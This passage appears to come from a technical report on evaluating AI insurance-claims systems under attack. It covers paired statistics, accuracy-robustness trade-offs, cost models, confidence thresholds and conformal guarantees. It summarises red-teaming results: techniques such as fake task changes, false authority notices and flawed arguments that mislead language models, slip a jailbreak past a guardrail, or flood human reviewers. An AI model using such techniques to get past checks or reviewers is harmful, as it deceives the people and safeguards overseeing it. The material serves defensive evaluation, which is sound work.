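Both systems were right or both were wrong on 338 of the 400 claims, so the difference in their accuracy comes from the other 62. B was right on 40 of these and A on 22, which puts B ahead by 4.5 points. The standard error of this difference is √(40 + 22 − 18²/400)/400, or 1.96 points, which gives an interval of 0.7 to 8.3. If the insurer ignored the pairing, the interval would run from just below zero to 9.0, and the insurer could not rule out a tie.

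The gain from pairing can be much larger. Hu and colleagues tested a small model with and without extra reinforcement learning. Each version's attack success rate had a margin of about 2.9 points either way, but the paired difference was 0.0 points, with an interval of −0.5 to 0.6.

Overlapping intervals don't show that two systems are equal, even without pairing. Li and colleagues tested a sentence that presents a harmful request as lesson material. With it added, Jev missed 9% of the requests it had originally flagged, and GLM-5.3 missed 25% of those it had flagged. Because the two intervals touch at 15%, they concluded that they couldn't separate the systems. But the difference is 16 points, and its interval, calculated from their counts without pairing, is about 5 to 27 points, which excludes zero.

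Clustering also affects paired comparisons. B's 4.5-point lead would be indistinguishable from zero at a design effect of about 1.4. With ten cases per technique, a correlation of only 0.05 between cases that use the same technique would produce a design effect that large. The insurer therefore lacks firm evidence that B is better against techniques of this general kind, although it knows which of these 40 techniques fool A.

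Planning the sample in advance avoids some of this disappointment. Miller's formula for the number of independent questions is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²,

where δ is the difference the tester wants to detect, V is the variance of the paired differences, and the two constants give a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. In his example, detecting a difference of three points takes about 969 questions. For the insurer, V is about 0.153, so detecting a difference of 4.5 points would take about 590 independent cases. At a design effect of 3.7, it would take nearly 2,200 cases, or about 220 techniques with ten cases each. Using fewer rewordings of each technique would be much cheaper. *evalci* (2026) is a software library that does the paired and clustered calculations.

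Pairing removes the effect of chance in which cases the testers drew, but it can't correct for attacks developed against one of the systems. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that the Shade attacker used in its tests had trained against Claude models, so comparisons between model families need caution. A larger sample of the same attacks would make the estimated difference more precise without removing the bias.

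### Testing repeatedly on one held-back set

Every calculation so far assumes that nobody chose the system because of its score on these cases. Suppose developers try 20 versions on the same 400 independent cases, and all 20 have a true accuracy of 90%. Each score has a standard error of 1.5 points. If the errors in these scores are independent, the highest score will be about 1.9 standard errors above the true accuracy on average, or around 92.8%, even though that version is no better than the rest. Versions of one system tend to fail on the same cases, which makes the effect smaller, while clustering among the cases makes it larger.

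Developers can overfit to a test set without seeing its cases. If they get a score after each change, they keep the changes that raised it, including those that raised it by luck. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues analysed this problem in 2015 and proposed a "reusable holdout". Developers send each version to a program that compares its score on the development data with its score on the held-back data. If the two are close, the program returns only the development score. Otherwise it returns the held-back score with some random noise added. Each answer reveals little about the held-back cases, so the set stays useful for many more tests, though not an unlimited number.

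An insurer can get much of the benefit with simpler rules. The person who holds the final test claims runs them only on release candidates, logs each use and reports only a pass or a fail. The insurer replaces the set after a few uses. Adversarial sets need replacing sooner than clean ones, because developers who learn which technique succeeded will normally block it, and the old cases then mainly measure whether the block works.

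### Attacks outside the sample

A confidence interval measures the uncertainty that comes from drawing cases at random from a larger collection. The insurer's testers chose their 40 techniques from those they knew, so the interval applies, at best, to techniques that similar testers would have chosen, and not to techniques that nobody thought of.

Kurakin and colleagues' results show how far off such an interval can be. When three weaker Gemini models ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted it in all 100 scenarios within 150 queries, although a second table in the paper puts its resistance to one of them at 99.1%. From the perfect score, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% on the attack's success rate. When Gemini 4 Argon itself ran the attack, the success rate was 13% on the same scenarios with the same query limit. Testing the weaker attackers on 1,000 more scenarios would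 have narrowed the original interval without bringing it closer to 13%.

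## Weighing accuracy against robustness

System A decides 95% of clean cases and 85.5% of hostile cases correctly, while System B manages 93% and 90%. Neither is better on both measures, so the insurer has to decide how to weigh them, and common methods give different answers:

| Method | System A | System B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all 2,400 test cases | 93.4% | 92.5% | A |
| Average with 1% hostile cases | 94.9% | 93.0% | A |
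| Clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate) | 85.5% | 90.0% | B |
| Minimum levels of 94% clean, 85% under attack | passes | fails | A |
| Minimum levels of 92% clean, 88% under attack | fails | passes | B |
| Expected cost per claim, 1% hostile | £12.80 | £15.86 | A |
| Expected cost per claim, 5% hostile | £24.00 | £23.30 | B |

### Averages, products and minimum levels

The pooled average is the share of all cases, clean and hostile together, that the system decides correctly. When 1% of cases are hostile, A's errors under attack lower its score by only a tenth of a percentage point. A buyer who saw only the pooled average of 94.9% could not tell that A gets about one in seven hostile cases wrong.

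Testers can also manipulate a pooled average, because they choose how many hostile cases to write. With 900 hostile claims instead of 400 and the same error rates, B would be slightly ahead. A vendor whose system is weak on hostile cases can add ordinary ones until the hostile ones hardly affect the average. Weighting the two sets by their real shares of incoming claims prevents this, but the average still treats a needless delay and a successful fraud as equally bad.

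Multiplying accuracy by robustness gives a low score to any system that does very badly on either measure. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) proposed such a score for AI agents, called net resilient performance, in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*. It is the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it, multiplied by one minus the attacker's success rate. Of the 13 models they tested, Mixtral-8x7B had the lowest attacker success rate, 19%, but it completed none of its tasks, so its score was zero.

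Multiplying accuracy by robustness still lets a strength in one make up for a weakness in the other. Among the 2024 models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 43.6%, because it completed every task, even though 56.4% of attacks on it succeeded. A model that completed 60% of tasks, with 27% of attacks succeeding, would have scored about the same.

This version of the product can also give a high score to an agent that does nothing useful under attack. An agent that completes 90% of ordinary tasks and shuts down at the first sign of an attack would score 90%. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) avoids this by using the share of tasks completed under attack as the first factor, so that agent would score zero.

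Net resilient performance can be calculated from ordinary task success or from task success under attack, and the choice can change how good a defence looks. On a set of open-ended tasks, *Kairos* reports a score of 50.8 for its own defence, compared with 43.6 for repeating the user's instruction after the untrusted text. But the agent completed only 37.1% of those tasks under attack, so the 50.8 must be based on ordinary task success. Using task success under attack, the score would be about 36.5, only two points above the undefended agent's.

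A tester who has the result of each case doesn't need to multiply accuracy by robustness, and can instead count the cases where the system succeeded on both. The small agent in *CT0* completed the user's task and resisted the attack in 55% of cases, which is a more useful figure than the 48% that multiplying would give.

*AgentAntibody* (2026) uses the harmonic mean of resistance and task success under attack, which can rank agents differently from the product of the two scores. Suppose one agent resists every attack but completes only half its tasks, and another scores 70% on both measures. The first agent has a slightly higher product (50% to 49%), but the second has a higher harmonic mean (70% to 67%).

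For a system that only makes decisions, the product in the table is the same as accuracy under attack. Ranking A and B by this product treats every incoming claim as adversarial.

Separate minimums for accuracy and robustness stop a high score on one from hiding a low score on the other, but a system gets no credit for exceeding them. The choice of minimums can also favour either system, so the insurer should set them before testing, unless a regulator or certifier has already done so. The insurer should then compare them with the lower end of each score's confidence interval. A's accuracy under attack could plausibly be as low as 82%, so the test has not shown that A meets an 85% minimum.

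Another option is to list every system that no other system beats on both measures. This removes inferior candidates without any weighting. Of the five ordinarily trained neural networks in TabularBench's loan results, only STG and TabTransformer would remain. The insurer's list would include both A and B, so it wouldn't settle the choice between them. It could also include a system as extreme as one that refuses every claim. If refusal is the right outcome for nearly all the hostile cases, neither A nor B would beat that system on robustness, so it would stay on the list.

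### What each system would cost

Expected cost takes account of both how common hostile claims are and how much each error costs. Suppose a wrong decision costs £200 on a clean claim and £2,000 on an attacked one. Manual handling costs £25 a claim, including the cost of staff errors. The attack share, p, is the fraction of incoming claims that are hostile. The average cost per claim is then:

- for A, (1 − p) × 5% × £200 + p × 14.5% × £2,000 = 10 + 280p
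- for B, (1 − p) × 7% × £200 + p × 10% × £2,000 = 14 + 186p

The two costs are equal when 4 = 94p, or p is about 4.3%. B's cost reaches £25 when 186p = 11, or p is about 5.9%. A is therefore cheapest below 4.3%, B is cheapest from there to 5.9%, and manual handling is cheapest above that.

With 10,000 claims a year and an attack share of 1%, A would save £30,600 compared with B and £122,000 compared with manual handling. Hostile claims would account for nearly a quarter of A's cost, although they barely affect its pooled average.

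These break-even points are imprecise because they depend on A's true accuracy under attack, which has an interval of 82% to 89%. At 82%, B becomes cheaper than A at an attack share of 2.4%. At 89%, B is never the cheapest option, and A is cheapest up to an attack share of 7.1%, above which manual handling is cheapest.

The assumed costs matter even more. The £200 applies to every wrong decision on a clean claim, but most of B's errors on past claims were needless referrals, which cost only about £25 each because a person then settles the claim. With referrals priced at £25, clean errors would cost £8.25 per claim for A and £5.25 for B, making B cheaper than A even with no attacks. If the same change were applied to hostile claims, B would stay cheaper than manual handling up to an attack share of about 35%. The insurer should agree on the costs before it sees any scores, because whoever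 sets them can largely determine the result of the comparison.

### Why the attack share won't stay fixed

The attack share depends partly on which system the insurer uses, because attackers send more claims when attacks pay. In the game that Dalvi and colleagues describe, the attacker knows the classifier exactly and alters a case only if the certain gain exceeds the cost, whereas a claimant has to guess whether an alteration will work.

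On the hostile set, 7.9% of attacks on A led to a payment, compared with 1.1% of attacks on B. For a £900 boiler, an attempt yields an average of £71 against A and £10 against B. If an attempt costs the claimant £20 in time and risk, only attacking A is worthwhile.

Comparing the systems at the same attack share therefore makes A look better than it should. When each system has its own share, A is cheaper only if 10 + 280p<sub>A</sub> is less than 14 + 186p<sub>B</sub>. If 1% of claims are hostile when the insurer uses B, A is cheaper only while its own attack share is below 2.1%, about half the 4.3% in the first calculation.

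Attackers may also change what they send. *Adversarial classification* (2018) gives the example of fraudsters who learn that very large transactions raise alarms and switch to smaller, more frequent ones. A similar change would raise the insurer's attack share but lower the cost of each error below £2,000.

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, look for Nash equilibria in a game between an attacker and a defender, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. The attacker weighs the gain from an attack against the penalty for being detected, and the defender weighs detections against false alarms.

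This approach suggests the insurer can reduce attacks without improving the system's accuracy. Suppose a person checks one in four of A's payments, and a claimant who gets caught loses the £900 and pays another £2,000. A successful attack is then worth £175 on average (0.75 × £900 − 0.25 × £2,000). That works out to about £14 per attempt, which is less than the £20 each attempt costs.

Finding the best possible decision rule is much harder. Hardt and colleagues show that, for general cost functions, even approximating it is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case. This is true even when the decision-maker knows exactly what each alteration costs the applicant. But the insurer only has to compare a few existing systems.

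### When the system changes the cases it receives

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, treat strategic applicants as one case of a broader problem, in which a prediction influences what it is trying to predict. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arrive when model θ is in use. The model's performative risk is its average loss on those cases:

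PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with case Z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ is the loss. A test on past claims measures the loss on cases that arrived while the old process was in use, which can be quite different.

Organisations often respond to changing cases by retraining or replacing the model, but this may never lead to a stable choice. Suppose the attack share is 5% in any year when the insurer uses A and 1% in any year when it uses B. Each January, the insurer switches to whichever system would have been cheaper on last year's claims. After a year with B, it switches to A because A would have cost £12.80 per claim against B's £15.86. A year later it switches back, because B would have cost £23.30 against A's £24.00. The insurer keeps alternating and pays £24.00 per claim in A's years, although staying with B would cost £15.86 every year.

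Perdomo and colleagues would call B performatively optimal, because it has the lowest cost on the claims that arrive when it is in use. But it isn't performatively stable, because A would do better on those claims. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and a small change to the model has only a small effect on the cases. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may not converge. Switching between A and B is a large change, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

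A stable model can also be a poor one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that search for a stable model arrive at the model with the highest performative risk. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves convergence only to stability, for the broad class of methods whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

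The insurer could estimate p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub> by using each system for a trial period. A short trial will probably underestimate both, because attackers need time to discover what works.

### The expected case and the worst case

Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003), in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared two ways to set up software that detects break-ins. One uses a fixed estimate of the probability of attack, and the other models how attackers will respond. In their analysis, the second approach usually cost firms less, because a fixed estimate often made the software too strict or too lax. When both approaches led to similar settings, the fixed estimate cost the same or less. It is also easier to obtain, because modeling attackers' responses requires information about what attackers gain and lose. Their later article on fraud, *Configuration of Detection Software*,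 notes that many firms nevertheless use the first approach, which assumes that fraudsters don't react to what the firm does.

Van Binsbergen and Marx (2007) replied in *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory* that ordinary decision analysis can handle strategic opponents just as well in many settings. The insurer's separate estimates of p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub> are a simple way to do this, because they allow attacks to depend on the system without requiring a full model of the attackers.

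The insurer will still be unsure of the shares. To keep the example simple, suppose the share is the same for both systems, with a 70% chance of being 1%, a 20% chance of being 3% and a 10% chance of being 10%.

| | System A | System B | Manual handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost at 1% | £12.80 | £15.86 | £25 |
| Cost at 3% | £18.40 | £19.58 | £25 |
| Cost at 10% | £38.00 | £32.60 | £25 |
| Expected cost | £16.44 | £18.28 | £25 |
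| Highest cost | £38.00 | £32.60 | £25 |
| Largest regret | £13.00 | £7.60 | £12.20 |

Regret is how much more a choice costs than the best choice for the same attack share. A has the lowest expected cost, manual handling has the lowest maximum cost, and B has the lowest maximum regret.

Expected cost is a sensible guide when losses are small and the insurer can reverse its decision quickly. If the insurer noticed a 10% attack share within a month and went back to manual handling, A's extra £13 per claim would apply to only a twelfth of the year's claims. Worst-case planning makes more sense when successful attacks are hard to notice. But its result depends heavily on which scenarios the insurer considers, since a sufficiently bad one would rule out any automation.

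A reasonable compromise is to use a realistic attack share but assume that attackers will find the most effective technique, because they copy what works. If every attacker used one of the three techniques that get about nine in ten bad claims past A, A would cost about £27.90 per claim at an attack share of only 1%, which is more than manual handling. B has no comparable weakness and would cost about £17 per claim against the most effective technique in the test. Talluri reports a similar gap for leading image classifiers, whose average robustness across types of alteration was 23.5 percentage points higher than their robustness to the worst type.

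### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

The insurer would not have to choose if it found a system that leads on both measures. Researchers who study image classifiers have long asked whether such a system can exist.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple problem in which high accuracy rules out robustness. Each case belongs to one of two classes. One strong feature indicates the right class 95% of the time, and an attacker can't change it enough to matter. Many weak features are each only slightly related to the class. A classifier that averages enough of the weak features is right more than 99% of the time, but an attacker can reduce its accuracy to below 1% by shifting each of them slightly, so that the average indicates the wrong class. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without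 an attack.

No classifier can do well on both measures in this problem. In an insurance version, the strong feature is an inspector's finding, and the weak ones are clues in the claimant's letter. Of 1,000 honest claims for sudden damage, the inspector wrongly reports wear on 50. A system that decides 990 of the 1,000 correctly must get at least 40 of those 50 right, so it must follow the letter over the inspector in at least 80% of such files. If the owners of 1,000 worn-out boilers rewrite their letters to suggest sudden damage, the inspector correctly reports wear on 950, and these files look just like the 50 honest ones. The system will therefore follow the letter in at least 80% of them and refuse at most 190.

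In this problem, a classifier with a clean error rate of δ has an accuracy under attack of at most 19δ. Clean accuracy of 99% therefore limits accuracy under attack to 19%, and 96% limits it to 76%. More training data can't raise these limits, because the honest and dishonest files look the same.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide a classifier's robust error into two parts:

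robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the error rate without an attack. Boundary error is the share of cases that the classifier decides correctly but that an allowed change could push across its decision boundary. If the insurer's tested alterations stand in for all allowed changes, A's 14.5% consists of 5% natural and 9.5% boundary error, and B's 10% consists of 7% and 3%.

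The equation shows where the errors come from, but it doesn't prove that reducing one part must increase the other. Zhang, Xing and colleagues show this with an example in which inputs between 0 and 1 are divided into narrow strips that alternate between two classes. The most accurate classifier follows the strips and makes no errors without an attack, but a small change can move any input into the next strip, so the classifier's robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error of only 50%, because no change to the input affects its answer.

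They also proved an upper limit on robust error. This limit can be minimised during training, and they based a training method called TRADES on it. TRADES minimises the sum of two penalties, one for wrong answers and one for answers that change when the input changes slightly. A setting controls the balance between them. TRADES reached about 57% accuracy under attack, while earlier defences reached at most about 47% under the same conditions. Talluri's review cites later work showing that, with some settings, TRADES also makes gradient-based attacks less effective without a matching gain in robustness, so its measured robustness can be too high.

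Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) gave the strongest reply in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They measured how far apart images of different classes are in four standard datasets. Apart from a few duplicates and very noisy images, the smallest distances were at least three times the largest change that attacks in such experiments usually make. If cases of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and an attacker can only move a case by less than r, a classifier that picks the class with the nearest possible case will always be right, because the altered case is still less than r from its own class and more than r from any other. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to these image tasks.

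But their proof does not provide a way to train such a classifier, since it requires knowing where every possible case of each class lies. The networks they trained still showed a trade-off. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, ordinary training gave 93.8% clean accuracy and 0% under attack, while one version of TRADES gave 84.5% and 48.6%. They reduced the trade-off on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, by adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout raised TRADES' clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. Ordinary training with dropout gave 96.7% clean accuracy but only 1.5% under attack.

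The two theoretical results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the data. An attack can make files from different classes identical in Tsipras and colleagues' problem, but not in Yang and colleagues' datasets. Insurance claims can be of either kind. If a claim for a worn-out boiler differs from one for a burst pipe only in a ticked box and a paragraph of the claimant's letter, a dishonest claimant can make the files identical, and no amount of training will enable a model to tell them apart. Photographs with reliable dates or an independent inspection can distinguish them. The insurer may therefore gain more from evidence that claimants can't alter than from a better model.

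Recent results for language models also suggest that robustness need not reduce accuracy much, at least when the attacks are planted instructions. Help Net Security reports that Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks after PIPETTE's training, up from 61.86% before. The difference is only three tasks if each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks ran once, but there was no sign of a loss. Standard injection attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time after training. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 attempts still hijacked up to 10% of 40 tasks chosen because the original model was weak on them. An agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks with the *Kairos* defence, which stopped most attacks, and 82.7% without it.

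Both results come from the developers of the defences, and other methods did much worse. In the *Kairos* comparison, changes to the prompt preserved success on ordinary tasks but stopped few attacks. A detector and a defence called CaMeL stopped more attacks but left the agent completing fewer than half of its ordinary tasks.

Training a claims system to resist planted instructions may be especially unlikely to reduce its accuracy, because the system never needs to obey a command in a claimant's letter. It does need to consider the claimant's arguments and facts, so making it resist false ones is more likely to reduce accuracy. In TabularBench, adversarial training improved both the accuracy and the robustness of one tabular model, TabTransformer, but severely reduced the clean accuracy of another, STG. The insurer therefore has to measure whether robustness reduces accuracy in its own system.

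### When one group bears the errors

Expected cost adds up errors without regard to who suffers them. B wrongly refused 25 of the 2,000 past claims, a rate that would mean 1,250 wrongful refusals in 100,000 claims. If 1,000 of those 100,000 claimants wrote through an interpreter and the refusals fell evenly, about 12 of the 1,000 would lose money they were owed. If 300 of the refusals fell on this group instead, the expected cost would be the same, but 30% of the group would lose out, compared with about 1% of everyone else.

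Defenses against attacks can cause this kind of concentration, for example if a system learns to treat unusual phrasing as a sign of an attack. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, describes research in which adversarial training led to large differences in accuracy and robustness between groups of data. It also covers a study that tried to even out accuracy between classes by adjusting their weights in training, and overall performance fell.

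*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of performative prediction, warns that some retraining methods may favour models with less variation in their data, which can increase bias. It describes an alternative method that trains models for the worst plausible mix of cases instead of the average one, partly to protect under-represented groups.

A system can also burden honest people whose claims it decides correctly. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) measures a classifier's impact by the cost of the behaviour it induces. Suppose the insurer requires every claimant to provide a £60 plumber's report to deter false claims. Honest claimants have to buy one too, and some can't afford it. The insurer's figures of £200 and £2,000 include none of this. The paper finds that, for a broad class of cost functions, a decision-maker who anticipates gaming and sets the rule accordingly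 burdens individuals more than one at any other Nash equilibrium. It also finds that the impact differs between groups, so strict rules can increase unfairness.

Setting a maximum rate of wrongful refusals for each group is easier to defend than setting a higher price on wrongful refusals in a vulnerable group. Any price would be hard to justify, and a large enough saving elsewhere could always outweigh it. With maximum rates, the insurer would first reject any system that exceeds the maximum for any group, then choose the cheapest of the rest.

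Such a limit may cost little if the group is small. At an attack share of 1%, manual handling costs £9.14 more per claim than B, so sending all 1,000 interpreter claims to a person would add about £9,140 a year, or 9p for each of the 100,000 claims. The insurer would need to know which claimants use an interpreter and test enough of their claims to detect the problem. Those claimants might also wait longer for a decision.

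## Sending doubtful decisions to a person

The insurer can let a system decide the claims it is confident about and send the rest to a person. This works well on ordinary claims, but an attacker can change the system's confidence as well as its decision.

### Choosing a threshold on clean cases

C. K. Chow derived the best rule for choosing which cases to send to a person in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a wrong decision costs 1 and sending a case to a person costs c. An automated decision with probability p of being right costs 1 − p on average, so a person is cheaper whenever p is below 1 − c. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), c is 0.2, so the system should decide only when p is above 0.8. A wrong decision on a clean claim costs the insurer £200 and manual handling costs £25, so c is 25/200,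 or 0.125, and the confidence threshold is 87.5%.

Coverage is the share of cases that pass the threshold, which the system then decides automatically. Selective risk is the share of those automatic decisions that are wrong. Suppose a system that only pays or refuses gives these results on the 2,000 past claims:

| Threshold | Decided automatically | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Cost per claim |
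|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 100 | 100% | 5.0% | £10.00 |
| 0.8 | 1,850 | 55 | 92.5% | 3.0% | £7.38 |
| 0.9 | 1,650 | 25 | 82.5% | 1.5% | £6.88 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 5 | 50% | 0.5% | £13.00 |

A threshold of 0.9 is the cheapest of the four options. Raising it to 0.99 would prevent another 20 errors, saving £4,000, but staff would have to handle 650 more claims at a cost of £16,250. The insurer should then check coverage and selective risk on its final test claims.

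A single threshold treats all errors as equally expensive. If a wrong payment costs the amount paid, the threshold for paying a £900 claim should be about 97%, while 75% is enough for a £100 claim. Several thresholds can also help when the system's probabilities contain errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) shows that Chow's rule is then no longer optimal, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For the insurer, that would mean one threshold for payments and another for refusals.

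### Why calibration doesn't protect attacked cases

Chow's rule therefore depends on calibration. In the table, 30 of the 200 claims with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 are wrong. That is 15%, the error rate expected of a calibrated system with an average confidence of 85%. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a system is calibrated. Zhuang and colleagues found two models, Kev 27B and JEV-27B, that were right almost equally often on individual cases but differed in how often they were highly confident and in how often their highly confident answers were right.

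Even if a system is perfectly calibrated on past claims, its confidence may be unreliable on attacked ones. Of the 1,000 past claims it decided with confidence above 99%, it got five wrong. Suppose 20 claimants now use a phrase that makes the system pay a bad claim with 99.5% confidence. The system is wrong on all 20, but its error rate across the 1,020 claims is about 2.5% (25 errors), which the insurer might not notice.

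*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, 2024) describes attacks that make a neural network overconfident or underconfident without changing its answer. The attacks needed few queries, and the defences tested against them had significant limitations. Because these attacks change no answers, their success rate is zero by the usual definition. Testers should therefore record the system's confidence as well as its decision on every hostile case.

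*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases, where the model can't reliably tell the classes apart, from novel ones, which differ greatly from its training data. Hendrickx and colleagues count inputs built to mislead the model as novel. A separate filter can check for novel cases before they reach the model. It may catch an invoice full of strange characters, but it would probably miss a flawed argument in a claimant's letter, because the argument is written in ordinary prose.

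### What attacks did to Jev's threshold

Hu and colleagues tested a threshold of 0.8, which TypeSafe uses in one of its examples, on the attacked questions in JevAdvBench. Under attack, the share of answers that passed the threshold fell to 58.7%, so a person would have had to handle the other 41.3%. Of the answers that passed, 23.5% were wrong, so 13.8% of all attacked requests (58.7% × 23.5%) ended in a wrong automatic action.

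These figures cover only Choice and Score questions that Jev answered correctly, with a confidence of at least 0.8, every time it received them without an attack. They leave out the 334 yes/no questions because Jev gives no separate confidence value for those. When Hu and colleagues sent the selected questions again unaltered, 99.4% of the answers passed the threshold, and none of those was wrong. The selection had already removed questions that Jev answered with low confidence, so the 99.4% does not estimate coverage on ordinary cases.

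The results differ greatly between attack techniques. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Technique | Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong automatic actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that the task has changed | 42.1% | 98.1% | 41.3% |
| False notice from an authority | 32.1% | 95.7% | 30.7% |
| Flawed argument | 33.3% | 81.6% | 27.2% |
| Irrelevant background | 41.5% | 56.3% | 23.4% |
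| Someone's opinion or wish | 37.2% | 41.0% | 15.3% |
| Changed characters | 72.7% | 10.0% | 7.3% |
| Order inside an option's description | 44.8% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| Rephrased sentence | 85.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| All twelve techniques | 58.7% | 23.5% | 13.8% |

A flawed argument often lowers Jev's confidence while changing its answer, and the threshold sends two-thirds of the requests that contain one to a person. But four in five of the remaining answers are wrong, so high confidence does not mean the attack failed.

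At a threshold of 0.99, the system acted on 37.7% of attacked requests and sent the other 62% to a person. It was still wrong on 7.9% of the requests it acted on, so wrong automatic actions fell to about 3% of all attacked requests. In the earlier example, this threshold also nearly doubles the insurer's cost per honest claim.

The search that produced these attacks didn't optimize for confidence above 0.8 or 0.99, so an attacker who knew the threshold could probably do better.

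The eight open models failed in different ways on the same attacks. Under attack, 78.5% of Decider-4B's answers were above the threshold, but 42.5% of those were wrong, so a third of attacked requests ended in a wrong action. Only 51.0% of Kev-4B's answers were above the threshold, and 4.8% of those were wrong. Hu and colleagues set example limits of at most 10% wrong actions and at least 60% coverage. Only CLM v0.1 met both, but it answers barely half of the unaltered questions correctly.

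Wang and colleagues tested a similar rule against LEVER, their attack with comments that add no facts. They included yes/no questions by sending any decision with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 to a person. The rule stopped 48 of 75 attacks that had worked without it. When LEVER searched again with the rule in place, it still succeeded on 13 of 60 questions, down from 21. With no attack, the rule also sent 56 of 216 correct decisions (26%) to a person. This is a more realistic indication of how often a threshold unnecessarily sends ordinary cases to a person than Hu and colleagues' preselected questions can give.

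A threshold can also fail when no reviewer is involved. Agentgateway's guardrail gave a known jailbreak a score of 2.5, above its limit of 2, and rejected it in all three trials. After Hu and colleagues inserted a flawed argument, the score fell to about 1.8 and the request passed all three times. They had found the argument by searching against a different question, without querying the guardrail.

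### Flooding the reviewers

An attacker can overload the reviewers without causing any wrong decisions. In the table above, an order written inside an option's description led to almost no wrong actions but sent more than half of the requests to a person.

Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 claims a year and uses the 0.9 threshold. Staff have time to handle 2,000 claims a year, and 1,750 (17.5%) fall below the threshold. A group of repair firms that submits a fifth of all claims then adds text to its invoices that lowers the system's confidence. Without the text, 1,650 of the group's 2,000 claims would have passed the threshold. If the text has the effect that Hu and colleagues measured on Jev, about 680 of those 1,650 claims (41.3%) now go to staff.

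Staff would receive about 2,430 claims a year, 39% more than before, at an extra cost of £17,000. The queue matters more than the cost, because staff couldn't keep up and the backlog would grow by about 430 claims a year. After a year, a new referral would wait roughly 11 weeks, and most of the people waiting would be honest claimants.

The effect can be larger where cases are free to submit. If a platform receives a million posts a day and refers 2% of them to reviewers, 10,000 extra posts written to confuse the system increase the number of posts by 1% and the reviewers' work by 50%.

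*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris, 2024) criticises fixed thresholds because they ignore how busy reviewers are, and proposes an algorithm that weighs wrong decisions against the delay from a crowded queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out that the cost of a referral varies when capacity is limited. If a long queue raised the insurer's cost of a referral from £25 to £40, Chow's rule would lower the threshold from 87.5% to 80%. That makes sense for honest claims, but attackers could lower the threshold by filling the queue first. The insurer could instead limit how much of the reviewers' time any one repair firm's claims take, and investigate firms whose claims suddenly become harder to decide.

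In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) show that attackers can also target systems that choose between several reviewers or models, by sending cases to the wrong decision-maker or overloading one of them. They propose a training method, SARD, that accounts for these attacks.

### A guarantee that assumes no attacker

Conformal risk control, from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), sets a threshold with a mathematical guarantee, even for a badly calibrated system. The insurer takes n past claims with known outcomes and gives each a loss L(λ), which is 1 if the system would automatically make a wrong decision at threshold λ and 0 otherwise. It then chooses the lowest threshold for which

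(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the highest acceptable rate. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next claim is an error. The expected loss on the next claim is then at most α. With 2,000 claims and an α of 1.5%, no more than 29 wrong automatic decisions may remain. In the insurer's table, 55 remain at a threshold of 0.8 and 25 at 0.9, so the method would choose a threshold somewhere between them.

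*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee is an average over both the past claims and the next one. An unlucky selection of past claims can produce a threshold that lets through more errors than α. The guarantee also requires a loss that never increases as the threshold rises. Wrong automatic decisions as a share of all claims meet this condition, but selective risk does not. If the system executes nine right decisions and one wrong one, a higher threshold might remove five of the right ones and raise selective risk from 10% to 20%. According to *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026), the original method can fail badly on such losses. The paper develops guarantees for some procedures that can handle them.

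The most important assumption is that the past claims and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. The next claim is then no more likely to be difficult than any past claim. An attacker violates this assumption by choosing text that the system gets wrong. Suppose the threshold limits wrong automatic decisions to 1.5% of ordinary claims, 5% of incoming claims are hostile, and 13.8% of those end in a wrong automatic decision. The overall rate is then 2.1%, even though the insurer has applied the method correctly.

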